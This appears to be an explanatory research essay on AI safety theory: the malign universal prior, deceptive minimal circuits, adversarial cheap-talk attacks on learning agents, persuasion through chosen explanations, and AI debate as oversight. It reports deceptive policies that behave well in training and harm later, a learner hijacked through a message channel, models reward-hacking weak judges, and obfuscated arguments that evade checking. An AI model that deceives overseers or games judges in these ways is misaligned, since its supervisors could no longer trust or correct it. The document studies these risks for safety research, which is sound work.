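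The inhabitants can't see how the program turns their universe into a string of bits. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines a civilisation that discovers that its physics is a very small Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It tries at once many ways to influence the output, but never finds out whether any of them work. It runs extreme high-energy experiments, arranges star-sized clumps of matter into patterns, and builds vast numbers of cameras.

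Michael Cohen objects that effort can't replace missing information. Suppose the machine has 80 instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible output rules, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess which one the machine uses. Cohen also doubts that sensible agents would devote resources to guessing.

Christiano replies that most of these rules print nothing meaningful, so they don't help honest programs either. A rule that happens to read one particular camera on Earth is also extremely unusual. The inhabitants only need the rules that read their signals to be more common than the rules that read that camera. Christiano is confident that they are, by a huge margin, because the inhabitants design their signals for this purpose and can send many at once. He grants that the camera has the advantage of coming much earlier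 in history. This answers Cohen's point about guessing, but the argument still depends on which kind of rule is more common, and neither of them calculates that.

### An attack or a correct belief

Even if simulators dominated the prior's predictions, those predictions might not be mistaken. If the simplest explanation of our observations is that someone is simulating us, perhaps we should expect them to interfere. Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for this reason, but partly changed position in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025).

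The universal prior doesn't account for the fact that something has to compute its predictions. Under this prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so specifying that they come from a robot's camera takes extra bits. The simulator hypothesis doesn't need most of those bits, because simulators who want influence would choose places where someone makes decisions. The prior may therefore give this hypothesis more weight than is justified, since we already know that any predictor of our universe is part of it.

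Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, in which our universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. A program that describes our observations directly must specify the laws, our starting conditions and the location of our planet. A program that describes a simulated copy must specify the laws, the simulators' starting conditions and the location of the copy, so the two programs could be about equally long. If the simulators make a trillion copies, each with about the same weight as the original, the copies together outweigh it by a trillion to one. A copy stops matching our data if its simulators intervene and nothing similar happens here, but they can start again with an untouched copy.

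Wyeth replies that the program must also specify when the simulators intervene. Fewer than 2ᵏ moments can have descriptions shorter than k bits, so moments with short descriptions become rare as time passes. A predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation. But this could take many years, and the simulators might still have some influence around important moments.

The simulators' universe must also be simple, develop intelligent life fairly early, and have plenty of computing power. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

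One commenter suggested that the problem lies in the agent's decisions more than in its beliefs. Simulators gain nothing from an agent that is certain to ignore them, as with the blackmail by imagined paperclip makers. Another commenter replied that an agent can't refuse to act on its prior, because it needs beliefs to make any choice. A malign hypothesis would make the agent start to believe that most of its available actions would end badly, and the agent wouldn't experience this as a threat from someone else.

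### The gap in computing power

Another objection is that the inhabitants lack the computing power to plan the attack. They live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. At best, they can simulate people who use a practical approximation. But people who want answers in a reasonable time will prefer fast programs, and a program that simulates whole universes before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. The inhabitants could then influence only the universal prior, which they can't calculate.

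The inhabitants would also have to simulate people whose prediction algorithm contains the inhabitants' universe. This simulation would always lag behind the real events, because the computer also has to simulate everything else in those people's world. By the time the inhabitants saw which of their signals the algorithm read, they would already have sent it.

Defenders of the argument reply that you can manipulate a process without being able to reproduce it. An expert on a government's advisory panel can guess how the government decides whom to trust and exploit that without building a copy of the government. The inhabitants might likewise predict roughly how others use the prior without calculating the prior exactly.

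This makes the attack conceivable but doesn't show that rough predictions are good enough for it to work. The inhabitants' approximation would contain programs whose inhabitants use an even rougher one, and so on, and the errors could grow with each level. The errors at deeper levels might instead matter less, as in a chess program that plays well even though it models deeper moves crudely. Without a formal model of the whole arrangement, we can't tell which would happen.

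### Errors at chosen moments

A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a computable version of the universal prior that includes only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time. It has a guarantee similar to the original's. Its total prediction error exceeds that of any program it includes by at most that program's length in bits.

Suppose an honest program is 1,000 bits long and never makes a mistake. Its weight stays at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while the total weight of all programs starts at no more than 1. Suppose also that malign programs have 99.9% of the remaining weight and all make the same false prediction. They all drop out, so the total weight falls to a thousandth of what it was. This can happen only about 100 times, because by then the total has fallen to roughly the weight of the honest program.

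The bound doesn't restrict when the errors happen. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can therefore wait as long as it likes to make the false prediction that helps it most. The trader that saves up its winnings to distort a single price exploits the same weakness. An agent can also make false predictions about actions that the user is then unlikely to take, so that nobody finds out. A hundred errors among billions of predictions may not matter much in weather forecasting, but in Xu's example, where the user is deciding which program to write and run next, one error could be enough for other beings to influence the decision.

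The time limit removes many slow simulations of universes, but it probably also removes the exact physics of our own universe, which would take too long to compute. The algorithm then has to find something faster, and the second commenter worried that this might be another predictor with its own goals. The first commenter doubted it, since running a hypothesis through another predictor takes a longer program than running it directly. The second replied that describing a complicated world can take more bits than describing a predictor that can learn about it.

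### Whether the smallest circuit can contain a daemon

Christiano thinks daemons are a real problem for the universal prior because the prior allows too much computation. In *Open question* (2018), he suspects that selecting only for efficiency would avoid them, and asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A circuit here is a loop-free network of simple logical operations, called gates, and its size is the number of gates.

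Suppose a circuit uses 10,000 gates to predict someone's behaviour and another 200 to work out whether predicting well would serve its own aims. As long as the answer is yes, we could replace the 200 gates with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would make the same predictions with fewer gates, so the original wasn't the smallest circuit that could make them. The new circuit also could no longer decide to stop predicting well.

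Christiano asks an easier version of Taylor's question. He asks only whether a smaller circuit exists that has the daemon's useful knowledge without its aims, not whether anyone can extract that knowledge.

The example assumes that the 200 gates are separate from the rest. In a real circuit, the same gates might implement both the predictions and the daemon's aims, so removing the aims would ruin the predictions. Christiano points out that someone could have obfuscated the daemon cryptographically, in which case no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one that still works. This rules out the most natural kind of proof, which would give an efficient way to remove the daemon, but a smaller circuit could still exist.

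Some tasks may also require a circuit that contains an agent. Suppose the task is to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that we are studying the early games and plays them to mislead us later. Even the smallest accurate circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, including the plan to mislead us.

Evan Hubinger gave a conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which is based on research at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. He considers a policy (a rule for choosing actions) deceptive if it performs well in training because this helps it get selected, and then behaves harmfully elsewhere. Such a policy has to use computation to check whether training is over, which is one reason to hope that favouring fast programs would eliminate it.

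Hubinger makes two assumptions. The first is that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by learning, so that it searches for a good policy for each task and then runs it. The tasks might be to classify images according to different sets of examples. The second is that for at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one, in which the circuit receives a task at random and must do well on average. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit as before, so it is deceptive whenever it receives a task for which the search finds a deceptive policy.

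A small circuit can run a deceptive policy because the fastest way to search for a policy doesn't necessarily find the policy that runs fastest. For example, the circuit might search for simple policies, which could be the most likely to contain agents with other aims.

One commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means or on whether the circuit performs a search. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can have some property on one of them, the smallest circuit for a single task can have it too. Whether the smallest circuit is ever deceptive depends entirely on the two assumptions.

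Another commenter challenged the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write down a good policy directly, but the smallest circuit could already contain the policy that a search would have found. Hubinger answered that a circuit can't store a separate solution for every task if there are enough tasks. A table of answers grows with each new task, while a learning procedure can stay the same size. For example, it is hard to do better than stepping downhill to find the lowest point of many different bowl-shaped functions. The commenter accepted that a table would eventually become too large, but still expected good built-in shortcuts to beat general learning.

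Even if Hubinger is right, the smallest circuits would be deceptive for only some tasks. Favouring small circuits would still not be enough to guarantee safety, because the preference applies to the circuit that does the searching and not to the policies it finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves open which training objective, if any, would make a circuit search only for policies that are themselves as small as possible.

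## Messages that persuade without adding facts

In Taylor's model, A can ignore B's message once it knows B's fact, but only because A is an ideal agent. Researchers have tested whether a message can change how ordinary learning programs and people act when they already see everything the sender sees.

### A message that repeats what the learner can see

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. Lu, Willi and colleagues added such messages to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2023). At each step, the learner observes the state of its surroundings, such as the angle of a pole it has to balance. It then chooses an action and receives a reward.

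The sender sees the same state s as the learner and attaches a message f(s), a short list of numbers. The rule f is deterministic and stays fixed throughout the learner's training, so anyone who knows f and s can compute the message. The sender can't hide any part of the state, change the rewards or the effects of actions, or see what the learner does.

Lu and colleagues prove two limits on this sender's power. The first concerns a learner that keeps its behaviour in a table, with a separate row for every combination of state and message. Because the sender's rule gives each state a single message, the learner only ever uses one row per state. If all the rows for a state start out identical, the learner has the same experience and learns the same behaviour whichever row the rule selects, so the sender has no effect on it at any point in training.

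The second limit applies to any learner that is certain to find the best policy in every environment of this kind. Adding messages creates another environment of the same kind with the same rewards, so the learner will still find the best policy and earn as much as it would have without them. There is no guarantee of how quickly it will do so, and a hostile sender may slow it down considerably.

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so a change that improves its behaviour in one state can worsen it in another. Suppose a simple learner has to estimate the values of two states. The true values are +1 and −1. Its estimate for a state is that state's own weight plus the message times a shared weight. All weights start at zero, and the learner splits each correction equally between the two weights involved.

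If the message is always 0, the shared weight does nothing and the learner stores a separate estimate for each state, as a table would. If the message is always 1, learning the first state's value sets that state's own weight and the shared weight to 0.5, so the estimate for the second state becomes +0.5 when it should be −1. Correcting this subtracts 0.75 from both the second state's own weight and the shared weight, which lowers the estimate for the first state from 1 to 0.25. If the message is instead 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, learning the first state's value moves the estimate for the second to −0.5, halfway to the right answer, before the learner has visited it. None of these messages contains information about the values, but they change how learning about one state affects the estimate for the other.

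Lu and colleagues tested neural networks on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum), moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), and playing a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained the sender by an evolutionary method, which tries random variations of the rule f, trains new learners from scratch with each variation, and moves f towards the variations that worked best. For Cartpole, this meant training 8,192 learners at a time over 1,024 generations, which took two hours on four graphics processors.

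Lu and colleagues evolved one sender to lower the learner's average reward during training and another to raise it. They trained ten learners with each sender and compared them with learners that received either messages from a fixed random rule or only zeros. Learners with the hostile sender did far worse than those with random messages or zeros, while those with the helpful sender learned faster.

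To find out why, they divided each Cartpole learner's experience into ten stages, from the start of an attempt to its end, and compared the weight changes computed from each stage. Changes from the early and late stages opposed each other when the sender was hostile and reinforced each other when it was helpful, which is the same effect as in the two-state example.

The sender in an older method of attack had more freedom than the evolved sender. It could change its rule while the learner was training, add randomness and practise directly against the learner. But it responded only to the learner's current behaviour, and the learner eventually learned to ignore it. The evolved sender did more damage because selection favoured rules for their effect over a whole training run.

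The researchers also trained pairs of senders to take control of a learner. The first sender's messages during training made the learner's behaviour depend on the message channel, and the second sender then used the channel to steer the learner. In Reacher, the learner had trained to move an arm to a blue circle, and the second sender made it reach for a yellow circle elsewhere. It did this almost as well as a program that controlled the arm directly, although it had only one attempt and had never encountered that particular learner. When random messages replaced the first sender's during training, even a sender that could practise on the finished learner didn't gain full control of the arm.

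The two proofs don't cover this takeover, because the rule for the messages changes after training. A table would then use rows that were never trained, so in those states it would act as it did before training. The second sender could disrupt it this way but could do little to steer it.

A hostile sender can manipulate the network because the sender has information about the network that the network itself lacks, even though the network has every fact about its task. After millions of trial runs, the sender's rule reflects how networks of this kind respond to extra inputs. This is a logical fact about the network, and if the network knew it, it could ignore the channel. The message also arrives while the network is still learning what the state implies, and it changes how the network learns.

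The simplest defence is to remove inputs that an outsider could control. Lu and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the task to identify them, such as a billboard in the background of a self-driving car's training videos, or a stock market order priced so far from the market that nobody will accept it. Finding such inputs automatically is harder, because a message that depends on the state is correlated with things that do matter. A monitor for unusual inputs might catch the second sender.

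Language models may respond to a message for several reasons at once. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates four of them in repeated games: the message's strategic content, the mere presence of text, the source the message is attributed to, and how the message interacts with the other player's observed behaviour.

People also respond to details that carry no information. In an experiment reported in *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants judged which of two states was true, knowing how likely each signal was in each state. Some signals were equally likely in both. Someone who is 80% sure of one state should still be 80% sure after such a signal, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one. But participants sometimes revised their beliefs as if the signal were evidence that both states were equally likely. They did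 this most often when the signal was a clue in a story, less often when it was a ball from an urn, and almost never when they were told outright, in the same story, that there was no information. Unlike Lu's network, the participants had already learned how the signals worked, but they applied Bayes' rule incorrectly.

### An explanation chosen after the record is in

A sender can also offer a new way of reading facts that the receiver already has. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), a sender and a receiver see the same record of past events. The sender proposes an explanation, which is a claim about how likely the record would be for each possible value of an unknown quantity. The receiver adopts this explanation if it makes the record at least as likely as the receiver's own explanation does, then uses Bayes' rule to make a forecast.

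Suppose a firm fails for five years and then succeeds for five. An investor assumes that the firm's chance of success has been the same every year and initially considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of any particular sequence of S successes and F failures is then S! × F! / (S + F + 1)!, and the forecast chance of success next year is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2). With five of each, the probability is 1/2,772 and the forecast is 50%.

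An adviser who wants the investor to buy says that new management took over in year six, so only the last five years count. Under this explanation, the results of the first five years and those of the last five each have a probability of 1/6, so the whole record has a probability of 1/36. That is 77 times the probability under the investor's own explanation. The adviser's explanation also implies a 6/7 probability of success, or 86%. The investor adopts it, although the adviser has added nothing to the record.

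The adviser chose year six because the record changes there. If the adviser had chosen year six before seeing the record, a factor of 77 would be strong evidence, because if the success rate were constant, a break chosen in advance would have at most a 1 in 77 chance of fitting that well. But an adviser who has seen the record can try nine possible breaks, one before each year from the second to the tenth, so the chance that at least one fits that well could be as high as 9 in 77, or about 12%.

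The investor can allow for this by treating the year of the change as unknown, with all nine breaks equally likely beforehand, and averaging how well each one fits the record.

| How the investor reads the record | Probability of exactly this record | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| The same success rate throughout | 1/2,772 | 50% |
| A new rate from year six | 1/36 | 86% |
| A new rate from some unknown year | about 1/212 | 82% |

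The advantage falls from 77 to about 13. The record is still evidence of a change, but the investor also has to consider how common such changes are. If one firm in ten has one, the odds of a change rise from 1:9 to about 13:9, a probability of 59%. The forecast for next year is then about 69%.

Averaging only the explanations the investor has heard doesn't help much. If the investor gives the constant rate and the change in year six equal weight at the start, the forecast is still 85%. To discount the adviser's story properly, the investor has to count the stories the adviser could have told if the record had been different. An adviser who can also cite new products, new laws and recessions has many more stories to choose from. If there were a hundred equally plausible stories, the one about year six would contribute a factor of only 0.77, so the investor would need support from some of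 the others before giving up the constant rate.

*Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes a stricter receiver, who accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every alternative. An investor who applied this standard to the firm would reject the story about new management even if it were true, because a constant success rate can also produce five failures followed by five successes.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give an example in which the persuader's story is false. An entrepreneur's first two companies fail and the next three succeed, with the same chance of success each time. Under the true explanation, this record has a probability of 1.7%, and the sixth company's predicted chance of success is 57%. Under the false story that only the last three companies count, those figures are 8.3% and 80%. The false story therefore makes the record 5 times as likely as the true explanation does, but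 this ratio falls to about 2.3 if the investor averages over the four points at which the chance of success could have changed.

Unlike an ideal Bayesian, the receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model doesn't start with a probability for every possible explanation. They compare receivers to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but couldn't have written it. The receiver also ignores the fact that the persuader saw the record before choosing an explanation. How well an explanation fits is a logical fact, and the adviser's statement that a break in year six fits 77 times better is true. The statement misleads only because the adviser doesn't mention having looked for the best break.

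The need to fit the record limits what a persuader can achieve. In another example, an investor, Pat, believes that 20% of managed funds are good and will buy one if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. One fund had high returns last year. Pat thinks 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns, so by Pat's estimates 35% of all funds do, and this fund has a 43% chance of being good.

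A broker could claim that all good funds have high returns and no bad ones do. The fund would then be certain to be good, but only 20% of funds would have high returns, so the claim fits worse than Pat's own view and Pat rejects it. The broker does best by claiming that all good funds and about 19% of bad ones have high returns. This claim fits as well as Pat's view and raises the chance that the fund is good to 57%, so Pat buys it. No explanation that Pat would accept can raise the chance further, because it can't exceed the prior (0.20) divided by the fit that the broker has to match (0.35).

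More data doesn't necessarily protect the receiver. Any simple true explanation fits a long, random record poorly, and a longer record gives the persuader more points at which to claim that something changed. Competition between persuaders has a mixed effect. Each has to fit the record better than the others, which pushes them all towards explanations that make the record look unsurprising and so give the receiver little reason to change their mind. Even an honest persuader may do better with a false explanation that overfits the past but leads to the right conclusion. The same pressure to fit the record could affect debates between AI systems if the judge favours the best-fitting explanation.

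Explanations can also help people, as when a doctor tells a patient what a test result means. The *Online Appendix* by Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore divides the effect of persuasion into two parts. The first is what the receiver gains by replacing their own explanation with the true one. The second is the further change from replacing the true explanation with the persuader's.

### Advisers and investors with the same record

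Barron and Fries (2024) tested this theory in an online experiment, reported in *Narrative Persuasion*. An adviser and an investor both saw ten years of successes and failures for an invented company. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, after year two and before year nine. Each chief executive's success rate was a random number from 0 to 100%. The adviser sent the investor the year of the change, the old success rate and the new one. The investor then estimated the new rate.

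Investors earned more, on average, for accurate estimates. A third of the advisers also earned more when the investor's estimate was accurate, a third when it was high, and a third when it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had. In one illustration, the true rate falls from 66% to 50% after year six. An adviser who wants a high estimate says the rate rose from 33% to 72% after year three. The investor's estimate depends only on the second rate, but the first rate and the year of the change make that rate fit the record better.

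In the version where neither side knew anything beyond the record, 180 advisers and 180 investors played ten rounds. Investors whose advisers wanted high estimates gave estimates 4.0 percentage points higher than investors who saw the same record but whose advisers wanted accurate estimates. Those whose advisers wanted low estimates gave estimates 5.6 points lower.

An investor who could calculate perfectly would have ignored the advice, because the adviser had no additional facts. Someone who finds the calculation hard has some reason to listen, since one adviser in three wants to help. So the investors weren't necessarily foolish to use the advice, but they were not logically omniscient, and advisers could exploit that. In a separate group whose advisers knew the true rates and the year of the change, the shifts were 5.1 points up and 6.4 points down. The groups took part more than a year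 apart, so comparing them directly is risky, but advisers evidently didn't need private information to have an effect.

Barron and Fries tested whether a story is more convincing because it fits the company's record. They gave each investor two stories about the same company, one from a human adviser and one from a computer program, without saying which was which. The program always gave the true current success rate. In some rounds it chose the other two numbers to fit the record as well as possible, and in others it chose them at random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the program's numbers fitted well than when they were random. The program's claim about the current rate was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the other two numbers.

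In one round, the program's story was the complete truth, and investors still chose the human's story 49% of the time. That figure includes stories from advisers who wanted the investor to be accurate, so it doesn't mean that half the investors were deceived. But overall, investors were no better than chance at identifying the true story.

The investors followed the theory only loosely. In the theory, investors always choose the better-fitting story, however small its advantage. Barron and Fries measured fit on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fit of the best possible story for that record, and estimated that an extra 0.1 made an investor only 3.2 percentage points more likely to choose a story. Advisers seemed to expect about this much inconsistency. When they saw that the rival story fitted well, they exaggerated less and sent stories that fitted better.

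A poor explanation can be less persuasive than no explanation. In another experiment, some investors saw only an adviser's claim about the current rate, while others also saw the supporting numbers. On average, the numbers made no difference. But investors who saw the worst-fitting numbers ended up about 3 points further from the adviser's claim than those who saw no numbers, while those who saw the best-fitting numbers ended up less than a point closer.

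### Which defences worked

Barron and Fries tried three ways to protect investors, with 180 new participants for each. In all three, the adviser knew the true rates and the year of the change. Without protection, investors whose advisers wanted high or low estimates were wrong by 15.3 points on average.

| Protection | Change in average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The investor learns what the adviser gains from | −0.7 |
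| The investor explains the record before hearing the adviser | +0.5 |
| The adviser can't see the record | −0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The third measure should have been the most effective if the adviser's main advantage is choosing a story after seeing the record. But these advisers knew the process that had produced the record, so they could guess roughly what it looked like. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much this measure would help against an adviser without private information.

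Telling investors about the adviser's interests made them more sceptical, but they still didn't know whether a particular message was a lie. About 30% of the messages from advisers with a reason to mislead were true, and investors became more sceptical of those too. Their average error fell by about 1.6 points when the adviser lied and rose by 2.4 when the adviser told the truth. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, although the rise on its own was not.

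A later experiment with chatbots, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), also found that disclosure makes people harder to persuade. A label saying that the chatbot was an AI and was trying to persuade them reduced persuasion by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a label saying only that it was an AI. About 79% of the people who received the added disclosure remembered it correctly, and the estimated reduction among those who took it in was 8.6 points. Being harder to persuade doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, as the investors with truthful advisers showed.

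Defences may work differently when the adviser has no extra knowledge, because investors then have less to lose by ignoring the advice. In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a plan to test this with 720 people. Some investors would give their own estimate first, and others would learn the adviser's interests. A third group would also be warned that advisers may distort their messages and have no additional information. The plan puts the average effect of persuasion without protection at 4.8 points, and the study would have a good chance of detecting a reduction of 2.7 points or more. Another registered study, *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, separately varies whether the adviser knows more than the decision-maker and whether the advice comes with a written explanation.

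## Judges and debaters, with and without the same text

The investors in Barron and Fries's experiment usually heard one adviser, and they couldn't tell when that adviser was misleading them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

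A judge may lack empirical facts, such as the contents of a document they haven't read, or only a logical fact, such as the answer to a maths problem they can see in full. Researchers can test the two cases separately by varying how much the judge sees.

### When only the debaters have the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater argued for one of them over three rounds. The debaters could quote the story. A program marked the quotes that matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant", a model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

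| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The researchers also made the speakers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. Judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotes.

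Debate helped here because it gave the judge more facts from the story. A consultant can mislead by quoting one true passage and leaving out another, but an opponent can supply the missing passage. Khan and colleagues note that this depends on the quote checker. Without it, a debater could invent a story that supported the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### When the judge has the whole problem

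Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained or explained the answer. In five others, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth task added images, which everyone could see. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

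On the tasks with a hidden article, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was without help. But every judge did best when given the article directly.

On the tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. On the task with images, debate made no significant difference.

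Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges usually agreed with a consultant even when it was wrong. When an opponent was present, they rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

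Newer models can gain from debate even when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge that could see the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

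The judge scored higher after hearing both the proposer and a critic than after hearing only the proposer in three of the five model pairings. The gains were 14.0 and 15.7 points on the logic puzzles and between 7.3 and 14.0 on programming, depending on the instructions to the judge. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The benefit came mainly from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

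Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairings, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion as evidence. In one of these, judges had done their own checking in 67–82% of sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With five pairings, the researchers can't separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability.

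When a critic finds an input that makes a program fail, the judge learns a logical fact that is hard to find but easy to check. The same is true of finding a rocket design whose hash starts with enough zeros. So debate can supply missing reasoning as well as missing facts, if the reasoning is in a form the judge can check.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two informed models work together to resolve their disagreement. With weak model judges, the collaborative protocol did better in 10 of 12 conditions.

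### Training against a judge

In these experiments the researchers told existing models to debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Training puts more pressure on the judge because it rewards anything that wins, including tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer.

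When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a second copy of the model learned to criticise the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so criticism closed a little under half of the gap between that result and the peak with the judge alone.

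The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. The researchers think training by debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless someone restricts the players.

### Recent tests with human judges

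In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden document. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant who argued for an assigned answer, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When several judges' votes were weighted and combined, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

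These are real improvements, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The judges saw the same question as the debaters but still knew much less about the subject, and they had no verified quotes. A further test measured whether a debate about one claim improved judgments about a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

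Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges with strong prior beliefs assessed claims about COVID-19. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, so model judges aren't always worse than people.

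A more demanding test of an oversight protocol is whether people judge better with it than by asking a good model for its honest opinion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simple ways of helping people check a model's answers and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, people who researched the question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), the researchers wrote that they knew of no public test in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than by consulting a modern frontier model that was free to choose its answer. The experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because their consultant had to defend an assigned answer.

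The newer results support the earlier finding that debate helps most reliably when debaters can show the judge facts it lacks. Unlike the earlier results, they also show debate helping some judges substantially on problems that everyone can see in full. However, all these experiments use questions with known answers, and most of the arguments are short enough for the judge to read in full.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

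To supervise work that no person could check in full, a judge would have to rely on arguments too long to read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long when written out in steps a person can check. Recursive debate tries to avoid this by examining only part of the argument. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach a step the judge can decide. If the opponent always picks a false step, the judge never needs to see the rest.

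Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported a serious problem with this plan. They had people debate physics questions, such as ones about an iceberg or a ball on a string, in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

A debater who has to defend an answer picks a related claim that would support it. The claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, enough repetitions will produce some false claims, but the debater who chose them doesn't know which ones are false.

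Factoring large numbers is a clean example. Suppose a number is the product of two primes, each about 300 digits long, and neither debater can factor it. A quick test shows both of them that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which one without knowing roughly where the smaller prime lies. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because choosing the right range every time amounts to factoring the number.

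Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The physics arguments worry them more because they look like honest ones. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random will miss the error 99% of the time. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, so the judge can't use the objection to tell the two apart.

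Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side. An expert may also have good reason to trust an answer without an argument that a layperson could check. The expert's confidence may come from experience with many similar cases, which is hard to turn into a series of steps.

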